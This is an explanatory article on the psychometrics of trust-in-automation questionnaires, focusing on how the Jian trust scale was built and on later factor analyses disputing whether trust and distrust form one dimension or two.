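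A very high alpha can mean that items are redundant. If a questionnaire contains "I can rely on the AI", "I can depend on the AI" and "The AI is reliable", people will answer all three in nearly the same way. The redundant items raise alpha but add little information, and they take up space that could go to another part of the construct, such as whether people expect the system to help them with unfamiliar tasks. Razin and Feigh therefore recommend keeping alpha below 0.95 or even 0.90, and suggest a mean correlation between items of 0.15 to 0.50.

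A fixed upper limit on alpha is a crude test for redundancy because alpha also rises with the number of items. Three items need a mean correlation of 0.75 to reach an alpha of 0.90, and items that similar may well be near-synonyms. Twelve items need a mean correlation of only 0.43, which is within the recommended range. Reading the items and looking at their correlations is more informative.

### Stability over time

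Alpha doesn't measure whether people would answer the same way next week. A person's mood can raise alpha because it shifts all their answers at one sitting in the same direction. Twelve items that correlate with each other at 0.5 have an alpha of 0.92. If half of their shared variance comes from trust and half from the mood of the day, and only trust carries over to the next sitting, scores from the two sittings will correlate at only about 0.46.

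Some psychologists therefore regard the correlation between two sittings as the real measure of reliability. *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, a study of a personality questionnaire, describes this view, in which alpha and omega are imperfect substitutes, used when researchers cannot survey people twice. *Internal consistency* (2013) objects that although personality should be stable, researchers often study states that are supposed to change, and insisting on stability can make them underestimate the change. This objection applies to much trust research. To check the stability of a trust scale, researchers would have to repeat it after a short interval in which people learn nothing new about the system.

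### Exploratory and confirmatory factor analysis

Researchers use factor analysis to examine the pattern of correlations between items, which alpha reduces to an average. A factor is an unobserved variable, like η in the equation, that could explain why a group of items correlate.

In an exploratory factor analysis, researchers let every item load on every factor and see which items group together. They also have to decide how many factors to look for. One method is parallel analysis, in which they compare the real answers with random numbers and keep only the factors that explain more variation than chance would produce. In the chatbot example with unrelated sets, they would find two factors. The seven accuracy items would have loadings of about 0.77 on one factor and close to zero on the other, and the five data-handling items would show the opposite pattern.

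In a confirmatory factor analysis, researchers specify beforehand which items belong to which factor. Software then finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations, and the researchers check how closely the two match. A one-factor model of twelve items uses 12 loadings to reproduce 66 correlations. The difference, 54, is the model's degrees of freedom, and it means the model could fail to fit the data in many ways. The one-factor model of KUSIV3 had no degrees of freedom, so its fit could not be tested.

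Suppose researchers fit a one-factor model to the version of the chatbot questionnaire in which the two sets of items are related. The best-fitting loadings are about 0.75 for the accuracy items and 0.63 for the data-handling items. These imply correlations of 0.56 among the accuracy items, 0.40 among the data-handling items and 0.47 between the sets, but the actual correlations are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. One factor cannot reproduce them, because it makes the correlations among the data-handling items too low and those between the sets too high.

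### Fit indices and the dispute over cut-offs

A fit index summarises such mismatches in a single number. The most common cut-offs come from a 1999 paper by Hu and Bentler. The last column of the table shows the results for the one-factor model just described, assuming a very large sample.

| Index | Meaning | Usual cut-off | One-factor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) | Misfit relative to the degrees of freedom; 0 is perfect | Below 0.06 | 0.14 |
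| SRMR (standardised root mean square residual) | Typical gap between real and predicted correlations; 0 is perfect | At most 0.08 | 0.09 |
| CFI (comparative fit index) | Improvement over a model in which no items correlate; 1 is perfect | At least 0.95 | 0.84 |

The one-factor model misses all three cut-offs although alpha is 0.92. A model with two factors that correlate at 0.67 would fit perfectly.

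Many researchers treat the cut-offs as pass marks, a practice that Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner (2023) argue against in *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices*. Hu and Bentler derived the cut-offs from simulated data with three factors and five items per factor. They tested whether the indices detected two mistakes: leaving out a link between factors, and leaving out an item's loading on a second factor. Researchers also apply the cut-offs to one-factor models, where neither mistake is possible.

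Groskurth and colleagues fitted models to simulated answers almost six million times, varying the number of items, the number of answer options, the sample size, the loadings and the estimation method. All the fit indices got worse as the models became more wrong, as they should, but they also depended on the other conditions, often more strongly than on how wrong the model was. When the model was wrong, RMSEA and SRMR usually looked worse for items with higher loadings, even though higher loadings are a sign of better items.

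The chatbot questionnaire also illustrates this. Suppose people answer more haphazardly, so that the correlations fall by half, to 0.3 within the sets and 0.2 between them. The two constructs are as distinct as before, and a one-factor model is just as wrong. But its RMSEA is now just under 0.06 and its SRMR is about 0.04, so it meets the cutoffs for both. Only the CFI, at 0.91, still indicates a problem. A team that reported only RMSEA and SRMR would conclude that its noisy questionnaire measured a single construct.

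Groskurth and colleagues recommend cut-offs tailored to each study. Researchers simulate data that resemble their own in sample size, number of items and loadings, then find which fit-index values separate a correct model from a wrong one. Tailored cut-offs are not necessarily more lenient. *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis* applied them to published models, and with one method of setting the cut-offs, 14% of the models passed on CFI, 14% on RMSEA and 33% on SRMR.

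One advantage of fixed cut-offs is that researchers cannot move them after seeing a disappointing result. Tailored cut-offs share this advantage if researchers choose the method in advance. With either kind, it helps to compare the one-factor model with a plausible alternative, since a model can meet the cut-off and still describe the answers much less well than the alternative does.

### Two factors from wording alone

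A factor analysis can show that answers form two groups, but not why. One common cause is that some items are worded positively and others negatively.

Zhang, Noor and Savalei (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Reverse Worded Items on the Factor Structure*, tested this effect with an 18-item questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking. In the original version, nine items are worded positively, such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems", and nine negatively, such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun". They randomly assigned 1,266 students to the original version or one of three reworded versions. In an exploratory factor analysis of the original version, all the positive items grouped on one factor and all the negative items on the other.

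The confirmatory analysis fitted a one-factor and a two-factor model to each version. The two-factor model grouped the items by their original wording, even in versions where all the items were now worded in the same direction.

| Version | Alpha | One factor: CFI | One factor: RMSEA | Correlation between two factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, mixed wording | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| All items positive | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
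| All items negative, using opposites | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.99 |

The two groups of items, which looked like distinct constructs when their wording differed, were practically identical when all items were worded in the same direction. Rewording can slightly change an item's meaning, as when "I only think as hard as I have to" became "I usually think harder than I have to". The one-factor model also fell short of the usual cut-offs for fit in the uniform versions. But the researchers assigned the versions at random, so the large change in the correlation is strong evidence that wording produced most of the split.

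van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013), in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, distinguish three ways in which this can happen. Some people tend to agree with any statement, a habit called acquiescence. Others read carelessly and miss a "not", or assume that the next item means the same as the last. A third group finds it confusing to deny a negative statement. The researchers cite a simulation by Woods in which careless answers from 10% of respondents were enough to create an artificial second factor.

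Among 700 patients who filled in a fatigue questionnaire, "I can concentrate well" correlated at 0.78 with another positively worded item about keeping one's thoughts on a task. It correlated at only 0.67 with "It takes a lot of effort to concentrate on things", which is closer in content but worded in the opposite direction.

Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing, can produce exactly the same correlations as those in the chatbot questionnaire. Suppose that all twelve items measure only trust, but seven are favourable and five unfavourable, as in the Jian scale. Trust accounts for 50% of the variance of each item, acquiescence for 10%, and random error for 40%. Researchers reverse-score the unfavourable items, so acquiescence lowers the scores on those items and raises the scores on the favourable ones. Two items worded in the same direction therefore correlate at 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and two worded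 in opposite directions at 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. A two-factor model fits perfectly, just as it did when the items measured accuracy and data handling, and no fit index can distinguish the two cases.

Scharowski and colleagues found that two factors described the Jian scale better than one. They accept that wording could also explain this result, but prefer to interpret the factors as trust and distrust because psychological theory gives reasons to separate the two, which the factor analysis cannot do.

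Wording all the items in the same direction would remove the split but not the habit of agreeing. If all twelve items in the example were favourable, every pair would correlate at 0.6, a one-factor model would fit perfectly, and alpha would rise to 0.95. But the scores would be less accurate, because the habit would account for about 16% of the variation in the average score. With mixed wording it accounts for less than 1%, because its effects on the two kinds of item almost cancel out. If carelessness and confusion are the main problem, however, mixed wording adds errors of its own, so van Sonderen and colleagues prefer a shorter questionnaire with all items worded the same way. The better design for a trust scale therefore depends on whether its respondents are more prone to agreeing or to carelessness and confusion.

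## How the most used trust scale was made

A team at the State University of New York at Buffalo developed the Jian scale under a contract with the US Air Force, starting with a study of vocabulary. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) described the work in a technical report, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, two years before the journal article appeared.

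Jian and colleagues thought that earlier questionnaires relied too much on theory. Researchers had chosen items to suit a particular idea of trust, assumed without testing that distrust is its opposite, and applied ideas about trust between people to machines. The team wanted to start from what people understand by the word "trust". They modelled their method on *Identifying factors of comfort and discomfort in sitting* (Zhang, Helander and Drury, 1996), in which 42 people rated the similarity of 903 pairs of descriptions. Zhang and colleagues concluded that comfort and discomfort are separate things, not two ends of one dimension, and the same might have proved true of trust and distrust.

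### Three studies of words

The team first recruited seven graduate students of linguistics or English, because they would presumably have a good grasp of word meanings. The students described trust and distrust in writing. They also marked each of 138 words from earlier questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri as positively related, negatively related or unrelated to trust. Their descriptions supplied 38 more words.

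The team then dropped 60 words, some because at least four of the seven students had judged them unrelated to trust, and others, such as "assertion", because the students disagreed about whether they suggested trust or distrust. Words from earlier questionnaires stayed on the list even if the students thought them unrelated. "Familiarity" was kept for this reason and later became the item "I am familiar with the system". The report gives the final number of words as 96, although its other figures add up to 116.

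Next, 120 students in six separate groups rated how closely each of the 96 words was related to trust or distrust, on a seven-point scale. Three groups rated the words for trust and three for distrust. In each set of three, one group thought about people, one about automated systems and one about trust or distrust in general.

The five words most closely related to trust in automated systems were "trustworthy", "loyalty", "reliability", "honour" and "familiarity". For trust in people, "honesty" and "integrity" replaced the last two. The top-five lists for people, machines and trust in general contained seven different words in total, out of a possible fifteen. Jian and colleagues concluded that people think of trust in machines much as they think of trust in people. But loyalty is an odd quality to expect of a machine such as an autopilot. The raters had no particular machine in front of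 them, so some may have answered from their knowledge of the word "trust" in general.

The team kept the words that ranked in the top ten for any of the three kinds of trust, which gave 15 positive words and 15 negative ones. This excluded "competence", "predictability" and "usefulness". Razin and Feigh point out that the selection favoured strongly emotional words over words about capability, although researchers often use the scale to measure trust in a system's capability.

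The last study had 30 students, ten for each kind of trust. Each student rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs of the 30 words, such as "love" and "sneaky", from "totally different" to "almost the same". This took one to two hours.

To find out whether ten raters were enough, the team summed the squared changes in the average ratings each time it added another person. The total became small after eight or nine people, which the team took as a sign of reliability. It would have shrunk anyway, because the tenth person contributes only a tenth of the average. But if everyone had clicked at random, the total for the tenth person would have been about 19. The actual totals were between 3.2 and 6.5, so the students did agree to some extent.

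### From clusters to statements

The team first tried a factor analysis, using the 120 students' ratings of how closely the words were related to trust or distrust. For trust in machines, it kept eight factors, enough to explain at least 75% of the variance. The factors were hard to interpret. For instance, "distrust" and "mistrust" fell on different ones. The samples were also small, as the six groups averaged about 20 students each. Boateng and colleagues' rule of ten respondents per item would have required 300 people for 30 words.

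Jian and colleagues offered another explanation for the difficulty. Two words can be equally close to trust without being close to each other, so ratings of closeness to trust may not be enough to tell which words belong together. They therefore applied cluster analysis to the similarity ratings. This method starts with 30 separate words, joins the two that people rated most alike, and keeps joining words and groups until they form a single tree. Researchers then choose a level of similarity at which to cut the tree into clusters.

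The team chose a level that gave about as many clusters as there were groups of words in the factor analysis, which was between 11 and 13. The number of items in the scale therefore depends partly on the analysis that the team had found hard to interpret. The cut produced twelve clusters, and the team wrote one statement for each. Half of them were:

| Words in the cluster | Statement |
|---|---|
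| Deception, lie, falsity, betray, misleading, phony, cheat | The system is deceptive |
| Beware | I am wary of the system |
| Cruel, harm | The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome |
| Fidelity, loyalty | The system is dependable |
| Honesty, promise, reliability, trustworthy, friendship, love | The system is reliable |
| Entrust | I can trust the system |

The report does not explain how the team turned the words into statements, and some of the meaning changed. A person who reads "The system is reliable" will probably think of a machine that rarely breaks down, but the cluster of words it came from also contained honesty, friendship and love.

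Razin and Feigh's more serious criticism is that the team built the scale from the wrong clusters, because the twelve groups match the tree labelled as trust between people, not the one labelled as trust in machines. A simpler explanation is that someone swapped the labels. According to the report's text, "fidelity" stood alone for trust in people but joined "loyalty" for trust in machines, and "suspicion" was grouped with both "distrust" and "mistrust" for machines. These descriptions match the trees only if the labels are swapped, in which case the items do come from the clusters for trust in machines.

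### Opposite words and opposite attitudes

The study's most influential conclusion, that trust and distrust are opposites on a single dimension, comes mainly from the ratings of the 96 words. The team calculated each word's average ratings for trust and distrust, then correlated the two sets of averages. The correlation was −0.96 for trust in general and −0.95 for both trust in people and trust in machines. Jian and colleagues inferred that anything besides a single dimension could account for at most 10% of the variance. *Towards an empirically determined scale of trust in computerized systems* (1998), a conference paper on the same research, also concluded that the two are opposites.

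These correlations across words show that a word close in meaning to "trust" is far in meaning from "distrust". Finding out whether a person can both trust and distrust the same system requires a correlation across people who have rated a system.

An invented example shows how far apart the two correlations can be. Suppose one group rates how closely six words are related to trust and another group rates how closely they are related to distrust, from 1 to 7:

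| Word | Average rating for trust | Average rating for distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Reliability | 6.2 | 1.9 |
| Familiarity | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| Hesitation | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| Suspicion | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| Betray | 1.4 | 6.5 |

The correlation across these words is almost exactly −1. Now suppose six people use a chatbot and rate it on several statements of trust and several of distrust. The table shows each person's averages, before any reverse-scoring:

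| Person | Trust in the chatbot | Distrust of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 2 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 |
| Chloe | 5 | 3 |
| Dev | 3 | 2 |
| Ella | 3 | 5 |
| Finn | 2 | 4 |

The correlation between trust and distrust across these six people is only −0.13. Ben relies on the chatbot's answers but suspects the company of selling his conversations, so he scores high on both. Dev has hardly used it and expects neither help nor harm, so he scores low on both. All six could still agree that "honesty" belongs with trust and "betray" with distrust.

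Jian and colleagues could not have calculated a correlation across people, because no participant rated words for both trust and distrust. Two features of the method pushed the correlation across words towards −1. Averaging the answers of about 20 people removed most of the differences between them. The seven language students had already removed most of the words that seemed unrelated to trust, which left mainly words that clearly suggested either trust or distrust.

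In *Pleasure, displeasure, and mixed feelings*, Schimmack (2001) argued that existing evidence could not settle whether pleasure and displeasure exclude each other, partly because researchers had asked about feelings in unspecified situations. Similarly, the students who rated words for "automated systems" had no actual system to have mixed feelings about.

The cluster analysis also does not show whether trust and distrust are opposites or separate attitudes. At the highest level, the 30 words formed one large group for trust and one for distrust. Opposites would form two groups because people rate them as very dissimilar, but so would separate attitudes. Zhang, Helander and Drury also found two groups in their similarity ratings and interpreted them as two distinct experiences.

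Ratings of actual systems suggest that trust and distrust in machines are related but not exact opposites. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) report in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* that the scale's two factors correlated at 0.69 after reverse-scoring, across 91 people in US Army experiments. The difference in wording may have lowered that correlation, so trust and distrust may still turn out to be opposites.

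Jian and colleagues wrote that researchers would therefore not need separate questionnaires for trust and distrust, which would make scales much simpler to design. The 1998 report gives no rule for turning the twelve answers into a score. According to Wright and colleagues, the instruction to reverse-score the five unfavourable items and combine all twelve answers comes from the 2000 article. Under that rule, Ben's suspicion of the company simply lowers his trust score.

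### What the developers left untested

The study gave the scale a better basis than a researcher's intuition, because Jian and colleagues asked people what they associate with trust. They also compared trust in people with trust in machines, which others had assumed were alike. Separate groups rated each kind of trust, so nobody could repeat their answers from one kind to another. The comparison revealed a small difference. When a word's average rating for trust was one point higher, its rating for distrust was about one point lower for machines but only 0.79 lower for people. Jian and colleagues suggest that the raters avoided extreme answers because distrusting people feels unpleasant.

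However, participants in the three studies only judged words. None of them answered the twelve statements or reported how much they trusted a machine after using it. The studies therefore could not show whether the answers are consistent, whether the statements measure one thing or several, or whether the scores relate to anything else.

The developers called the scale "proposed" and wrote that researchers should validate it in experiments. They suggested letting an automated system get worse and seeing whether people both relied on it less and gave it lower ratings. They also suggested checking whether changes in a system's quality affected the ratings consistently, across different people or in the same people over time. They expected that the scale, "once validated", would help predict how well people and machines perform together.

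They were less clear about what the scale should measure. In their discussion, they describe it as measuring a general feeling of trust in automated systems, which could serve as a baseline for predicting trust in a particular system. But on the form they printed, respondents give their impression of "the system while operating a machine", and later researchers have mostly applied the scale to particular systems, as Scharowski and colleagues did with their chatbots and cars. Evidence that the scale works for one of these uses does not automatically show that it works for the other.

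The HRI Scale Database, George Mason University's online collection of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, uses 13 criteria to assess how scales were constructed. The Jian scale meets 6 of them. Its developers reported where the words came from, how they chose among them and what the final items were. They did not define trust or report a test of reliability or validity. Without a definition of trust, the scale's content validity is especially hard to judge.

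### Why the scale spread

Researchers adopted the scale widely despite these gaps. Razin and Feigh examined 173 experiments on trust in machines published up to June 2021 and found the Jian scale in 21.7% of them. The next most common questionnaire, which Bonnie Muir developed in the 1980s and 1990s, appeared in 8.0%. Razin and Feigh also counted 1,027 citations of the Jian scale on Google Scholar, 473 of them in experimental work. According to Wright and colleagues, the scale had passed 1,400 citations by 2024.

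Much of the scale's popularity comes from its convenience. It has only twelve short items, and the developers published all of them as a form that researchers could copy. Every item refers to "the system" or could apply to any system, so the same form can be used for an aircraft display, a robot or a chatbot. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), a review of how researchers have used the scale, likewise attributes the popularity of trust questionnaires to their availability and ease of use. It also warns that researchers can easily undermine a validated questionnaire by altering parts of it.

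The scale's age and reputation probably also helped it become widely used. It was available before most of its competitors, and its developers could say that it came from data. Razin and Feigh observe that established researchers tend to choose measures they already know, while newcomers struggle to choose among dozens of alternatives. The most cited scale is a natural choice for a newcomer, and using it allows comparison with earlier results. Each new study then adds a citation, which makes the scale look safer to the next researcher even if the study adds no evidence of validity.

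Researchers were much slower to validate the scale. Spain and colleagues published a factor analysis of it in 2008, eight years after the journal article, but did not test its validity in other ways. In 2019, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues asked in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* whether the scale skews answers towards trust. In 2025, *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* still described the scale as the most widely used self-report measure of its kind and noted that it had received little validation in more than 20 years.

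## Later factor analyses of the most used scale

Spain, Bustamante and Bliss (2008), in *Towards an empirically developed scale for system trust*, published the first factor analysis of people's answers to the Jian scale, whose developers had studied only ratings of words. Spain and colleagues found two factors in ratings of automation, one containing the seven favourable items and the other containing the five unfavourable items, such as "The system is deceptive".

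Scharowski and colleagues later described the factors in this result as independent, while Melanie McGrath and three co-authors, in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, described them as correlated. If the factors were uncorrelated, knowing how much someone trusts a system would not help predict how much they distrust it. Correlated factors could both be part of one broader attitude.

In 2023, Perrig, Scharowski and Brühlmann tested the scale with an AI system that estimated property values. Two factors described the answers acceptably only after the researchers removed two items. They recommended dropping "I am familiar with the system", which goes back to a word that the language students in the 1998 study had judged unrelated to trust. They also tested Hoffman and colleagues' proposed questionnaire for explainable AI, which performed well after they removed one item.

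As Scharowski and colleagues later pointed out, participants in the 2023 study faced little risk and saw only a system that worked well. The results therefore could not show whether the scale detects distrust when a system deserves it.

### Good and bad chatbots and cars

The experiment with 1,485 US residents filled this gap. Each person saw one good system and one bad one, either a good car and a bad chatbot or the reverse. This produced 2,970 completed questionnaires, about 740 for each of the four videos. Scharowski and colleagues then fitted a one-factor and a two-factor model to all the answers together:

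| Model | RMSEA | SRMR | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.887 |
| Two factors | 0.103 | 0.051 | 0.952 |
| Cut-off the researchers chose | below 0.06 | at most 0.08 | at least 0.95 |

The one-factor model failed on every index. The two-factor model passed on SRMR and narrowly on CFI, but missed the researchers' own cut-off for RMSEA by a wide margin. Groskurth and colleagues showed that RMSEA tends to look worse when loadings are high, and four items here had loadings of about 0.95. Even so, the model probably leaves something out. The results are good evidence that two factors describe the answers better than one, but weaker evidence that the two-factor model fits well.

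Nearly all the improvement came from the unfavourable items. Their loadings rose from 0.48–0.75 in the one-factor model to 0.68–0.82 in the two-factor model, while those of the favourable items hardly changed. The single factor therefore mostly reflected the favourable items.

Of those items, the four about confidence, dependability, reliability and trust were almost interchangeable, since their loadings of 0.95 imply correlations of about 0.9 between them. The familiarity item again had the lowest loading of the favourable items, at 0.49.

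Alpha was 0.94 for the trust items and 0.88 for the distrust items, and the two scores correlated at −0.70. Scharowski and colleagues contrast this correlation with the almost perfect ones that Jian and colleagues reported, but those were calculated across words rather than people.

The researchers strongly advise against combining all twelve items into one score. They recommend reporting two separate averages, one for the seven trust items and one for the five distrust items, without reverse-scoring the distrust items. They also urge other teams to check how the scale performs in their own data before interpreting the results.

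### What happens when good and bad systems are analysed together

Analysing ratings of good and bad systems together can make items correlate even if they are unrelated among people who saw the same system. Suppose two items each average 5 among people who saw a good chatbot and 2 among people who saw a bad one. Within each group, the two items are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1.2. If the groups are the same size, combining them gives a correlation of 0.61, because both averages are lower for the bad chatbot. Twelve such items would have an alpha of 0.95.

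The averages and standard deviations that Scharowski and colleagues published allow an estimate of this effect in their data. Removing the differences between the four videos shrinks the correlation between trust and distrust from −0.70 to about −0.46. Trust and distrust were therefore much further from being opposites among people who had watched the same video than in the published correlation. Some of the drop may have occurred because trust in the bad systems averaged about 2 on a scale that started at 1, which left little room for lower ratings.

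Pooling is therefore unlikely to have created the second factor. It made all twelve items rise and fall together (after reverse-scoring), which should have helped the one-factor model, but it still fitted badly.

It did make the two-factor model look better than it would have for a single system. In the first version of their paper, from 2024, Scharowski and colleagues also tested the model on each video separately. They used ten items, leaving out the familiarity item and "I am wary of the AI", which had loaded almost equally on both factors.

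| Answers analysed | RMSEA | SRMR | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four videos | 0.110 | 0.053 | 0.961 |
| Good car | 0.120 | 0.087 | 0.934 |
| Bad car | 0.109 | 0.137 | 0.940 |
| Good chatbot | 0.110 | 0.078 | 0.943 |
| Bad chatbot | 0.064 | 0.048 | 0.982 |

The model met the cut-offs for SRMR and CFI for the combined answers. It missed the CFI cut-off for three of the four videos, and Scharowski and colleagues called the fit for those videos inadequate. It came close to meeting all three cut-offs only for the bad chatbot.

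The published article kept all twelve items and combined the data from the videos, on the grounds that the individual items performed similarly in each. But items can have similar averages and spreads in two groups and still relate to each other differently. The published structure may therefore not hold in data from a single working chatbot.

These results also leave measurement invariance uncertain. Scharowski and colleagues treated similar fit across the videos as a sign of it, but a full test would check whether each item has the same loading and intercept for cars as for chatbots. Without that test, a difference in average trust between cars and chatbots could partly reflect differences in how people read the items. For example, "The AI provides security" may mean physical safety to someone watching a car and data protection to someone watching a chatbot.

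### Written scenarios with different AI systems

McGrath and colleagues judged the original scoring more favourably. They ran two studies, each with 270 people from the United States. Each participant read one short scenario about an AI system that had served them well or badly, then filled in the Jian scale.

The first study varied how well the technology performed. Some participants read that a virtual assistant on a comparison website had helped them choose a mobile phone plan. In the good version, they took its top recommendation and were happy with it. In the bad version, the plan had poor reception and too little data, and they were stuck with it for six months. Other participants read about a self-driving car or a medical diagnosis app.

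The second study varied integrity and used a flight booking app instead of the medical one. In the bad version of the phone scenario, the assistant put plans from paying companies first without saying so, and the reader ended up with a plan that cost more than necessary. In the good version, it ranked plans by quality, regardless of sponsorship.

McGrath and colleagues averaged all twelve items into one score after reversing the unfavourable ones. The good version received higher scores in all six comparisons. For the self-driving car in the first study, the averages were 4.55 and 2.95. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, ranged from 1.5 to 2.5, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large.

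The researchers also asked about participants' general readiness to trust machines and people. Readiness to trust machines correlated with scale scores at 0.41 to 0.67 among those who read a good version. The correlation was close to zero among those who read a bad version in the first study. McGrath and colleagues suggest that when a system fails, people's expectations of flawless machines may matter more than their general trust in machines. Readiness to trust people was mostly unrelated to the scores, although the researchers had predicted a positive correlation.

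The scores were closely related to what participants said they would do. In the first study, the scenario version, participants' background and their general readiness to trust together explained between 35% and 64% of the variation in intentions to use the system. Adding the trust score raised this to between 73% and 88%. The scale therefore captured differences between people who had read the same scenario.

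Part of this close relationship may come from similar wording. The questions about intentions included "I would follow the system's recommendation", and participants answered them just after rating statements such as "I can trust the system". Both sets of answers are also self-reports about an imagined situation. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people do not always act on their intentions and call for studies of actual behaviour.

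### The same two factors, a different conclusion

The exploratory factor analysis in the first vignette study also produced two factors. Four unfavourable items loaded on one and the seven favourable items on the other, while "I am wary of the system" again loaded on both. This item may be ambiguous because a careful person can be wary of a car they trust.

In the second study, McGrath and colleagues compared two versions of the two-factor model. The version that grouped the wariness item with the other unfavourable items fitted better, with a CFI of 0.96 and an RMSEA of 0.09. They called the fit adequate to good, although the RMSEA was above the 0.06 cut-off they cited. The comparison did not include a one-factor model, which is what averaging all the items into one score implies.

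Their argument for a single score rests mainly on alpha, which was 0.94 in both studies. They reason that such high consistency suggests the items measure a similar construct. But alpha can exceed 0.90 when a questionnaire measures two related constructs, so a high alpha doesn't show that there is only one. Combining good and bad scenarios also raised alpha. If measurement error was the same in all scenarios, alpha among people who read the same scenario would still have been about 0.89 in the first study, so pooling explains only a small part of the figure.

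| | Scharowski and colleagues | McGrath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,485, two videos each | 270 per study, one scenario each |
| Fit of two factors | RMSEA 0.103, CFI 0.952 | RMSEA 0.09, CFI 0.96 |
| Alpha | 0.94 for trust, 0.88 for distrust | 0.94 for all twelve items |
| Good and bad systems | Large differences in both scores | Large differences in the single score |
| Scoring | Two averages | One average |

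The two teams have similar data and disagree mainly about which evidence to base the scoring on. The large differences between good and bad systems support using the scale to detect a serious failure, whichever way researchers score it. In the video experiment, system quality accounted for 45% of the variation in trust scores and 41% in distrust scores. When both scores change this much in opposite directions, a single average will change too.

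A single average can hide an effect when something moves trust and distrust in the same direction. Suppose a chatbot's maker adds a page about what the chatbot does well and where it makes mistakes. The page raises the average of the seven trust items by 0.5 and the average of the five distrust items by 0.7. The combined score does not change, because the rise in total trust (7 × 0.5 = 3.5) cancels the rise in total distrust (5 × 0.7 = 3.5). A team that looked only at the combined score would conclude that the page had no effect.

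The correlations with intentions support using the scores to predict what people say they will do, but they do not show that all twelve items are needed. Across the scenarios in both studies, the five unfavourable items correlated with intentions at between 0.31 and 0.80, and the four items about confidence, dependability, reliability and trust at between 0.71 and 0.92. McGrath and colleagues used three of these four items for a short form of the scale.

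Both teams' factor analyses, the most relevant evidence on whether one number can summarise the answers, suggest that a single score leaves something out. The safest practice is to report the trust and distrust averages separately, because readers cannot recover them from the combined score. Readers who want the traditional score can calculate it by subtracting the distrust average from 8, multiplying the result by 5, adding 7 times the trust average and dividing the total by 12.

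### The case for treating distrust as separate

A scale can produce separate scores for trust and distrust even if the two are not separate attitudes. Researchers were arguing about whether they are separate long before they applied the Jian scale to AI, and Scharowski and Perrig (2023) review the dispute in *Distrust in (X)AI*. In 1998, Roy Lewicki and colleagues drew on the work of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann to make an influential case for separating the two.

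Luhmann saw trust and distrust as two ways to cope with uncertainty. A person who trusts disregards bad outcomes and takes a risk, while a person who distrusts concentrates on them and takes precautions. He thought trust was the calmer of the two. Lewicki and colleagues associated trust with hope, faith and confidence, and distrust with fear, scepticism and cynicism. They argued that lacking hope is different from being afraid, so a person can have much or little of either trust or distrust.

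This gives four combinations of trust and distrust, which Scharowski and colleagues illustrate with a chatbot. A new user has no reason to trust or distrust it. Someone who has seen it write good poems may trust it without distrusting it, and someone who has received inaccurate scientific references may distrust it without trusting it. Someone who has experienced both may trust it with poems but check every reference.

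Scharowski and colleagues argue that a single score cannot show whether low trust comes from distrust or from ignorance. This is true of an average of the trust items alone, since a newcomer to the system and a disappointed user could both score 1. The traditional twelve-item average does separate them. A newcomer who answers 1 ("not at all") to everything scores 3.5 after the distrust items are reverse-scored, while a user who gives every trust item a 1 and every distrust item a 7 scores 1. However, a person with strong mixed feelings who answers 7 to everything scores 4.5, so this person and the newcomer both score near the scale's midpoint of 4.

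Another argument for two dimensions is that people can have mixed feelings. Smokers who want to quit can like and dislike cigarettes at the same time. McKnight and Chervany gave the example of Roosevelt and Stalin, who both trusted and distrusted each other as allies in the Second World War. Scharowski and Perrig also cite brain-imaging studies that link trust to areas involved in reward and prediction, and distrust to areas involved in intense emotion and fear of loss.

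### The case for a single dimension

In 2007, Schoorman, Mayer and Davis, who had written the influential 1995 definition of trust, rejected the distinction between trust and distrust. McKnight and Chervany had stated that most theorists now regarded the two as separate constructs and as opposites. Schoorman and colleagues replied that separating them adds little if they are opposites. They saw no sound evidence for a difference and objected that researchers who studied distrust had merely reversed their measures of trust.

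The examples of mixed feelings also have a simpler explanation. Roosevelt may have trusted Stalin to fight Germany but distrusted his plans for after the war. Each attitude could lie on a single dimension from distrust to trust. Similarly, a user could trust a chatbot to write poems but distrust the references it gives. Researchers would learn more by asking about each task separately, because high scores for both trust and distrust don't show what the user trusts the chatbot to do.

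The brain-imaging results are compatible with either view. Warmth and cold stimulate different nerve endings in the skin, although temperature is a single dimension.

### Wording as the cause of the second factor

The most direct challenge to the two-factor results is that every item on one factor is favourable and every item on the other is unfavourable. Careless reading and a habit of agreeing can separate items this way. Scharowski and Perrig add that people with a neutral opinion tend to answer near the midpoint and may agree slightly with both kinds of item. A participant with no strong view of a chatbot could then appear to trust and distrust it at once.

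Usability research had already faced this problem with the System Usability Scale, a short questionnaire about how easy a product is to use. It also mixes favourable and unfavourable items, and these also split into two factors. Lewis and Sauro recommended treating the scale as a measure of one construct because dividing it by tone made no theoretical sense. Scharowski and colleagues argue that their case is different because theory supports distrust as a separate attitude. McGrath and colleagues say that wording may have caused their two factors, and that both may belong to a broader construct of trust.

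The reply justifies keeping the two scores apart while the question is open, but it makes the factor analysis weak evidence for two attitudes.

Scharowski and colleagues also compared scores on the scale with the mood participants reported after each video. Positive mood correlated at 0.41 with trust and −0.17 with distrust. Negative mood correlated at −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust. If distrust were simply the reverse of trust, each mood should correlate equally strongly with both, in opposite directions. The researchers conclude that trust and distrust may be distinct.

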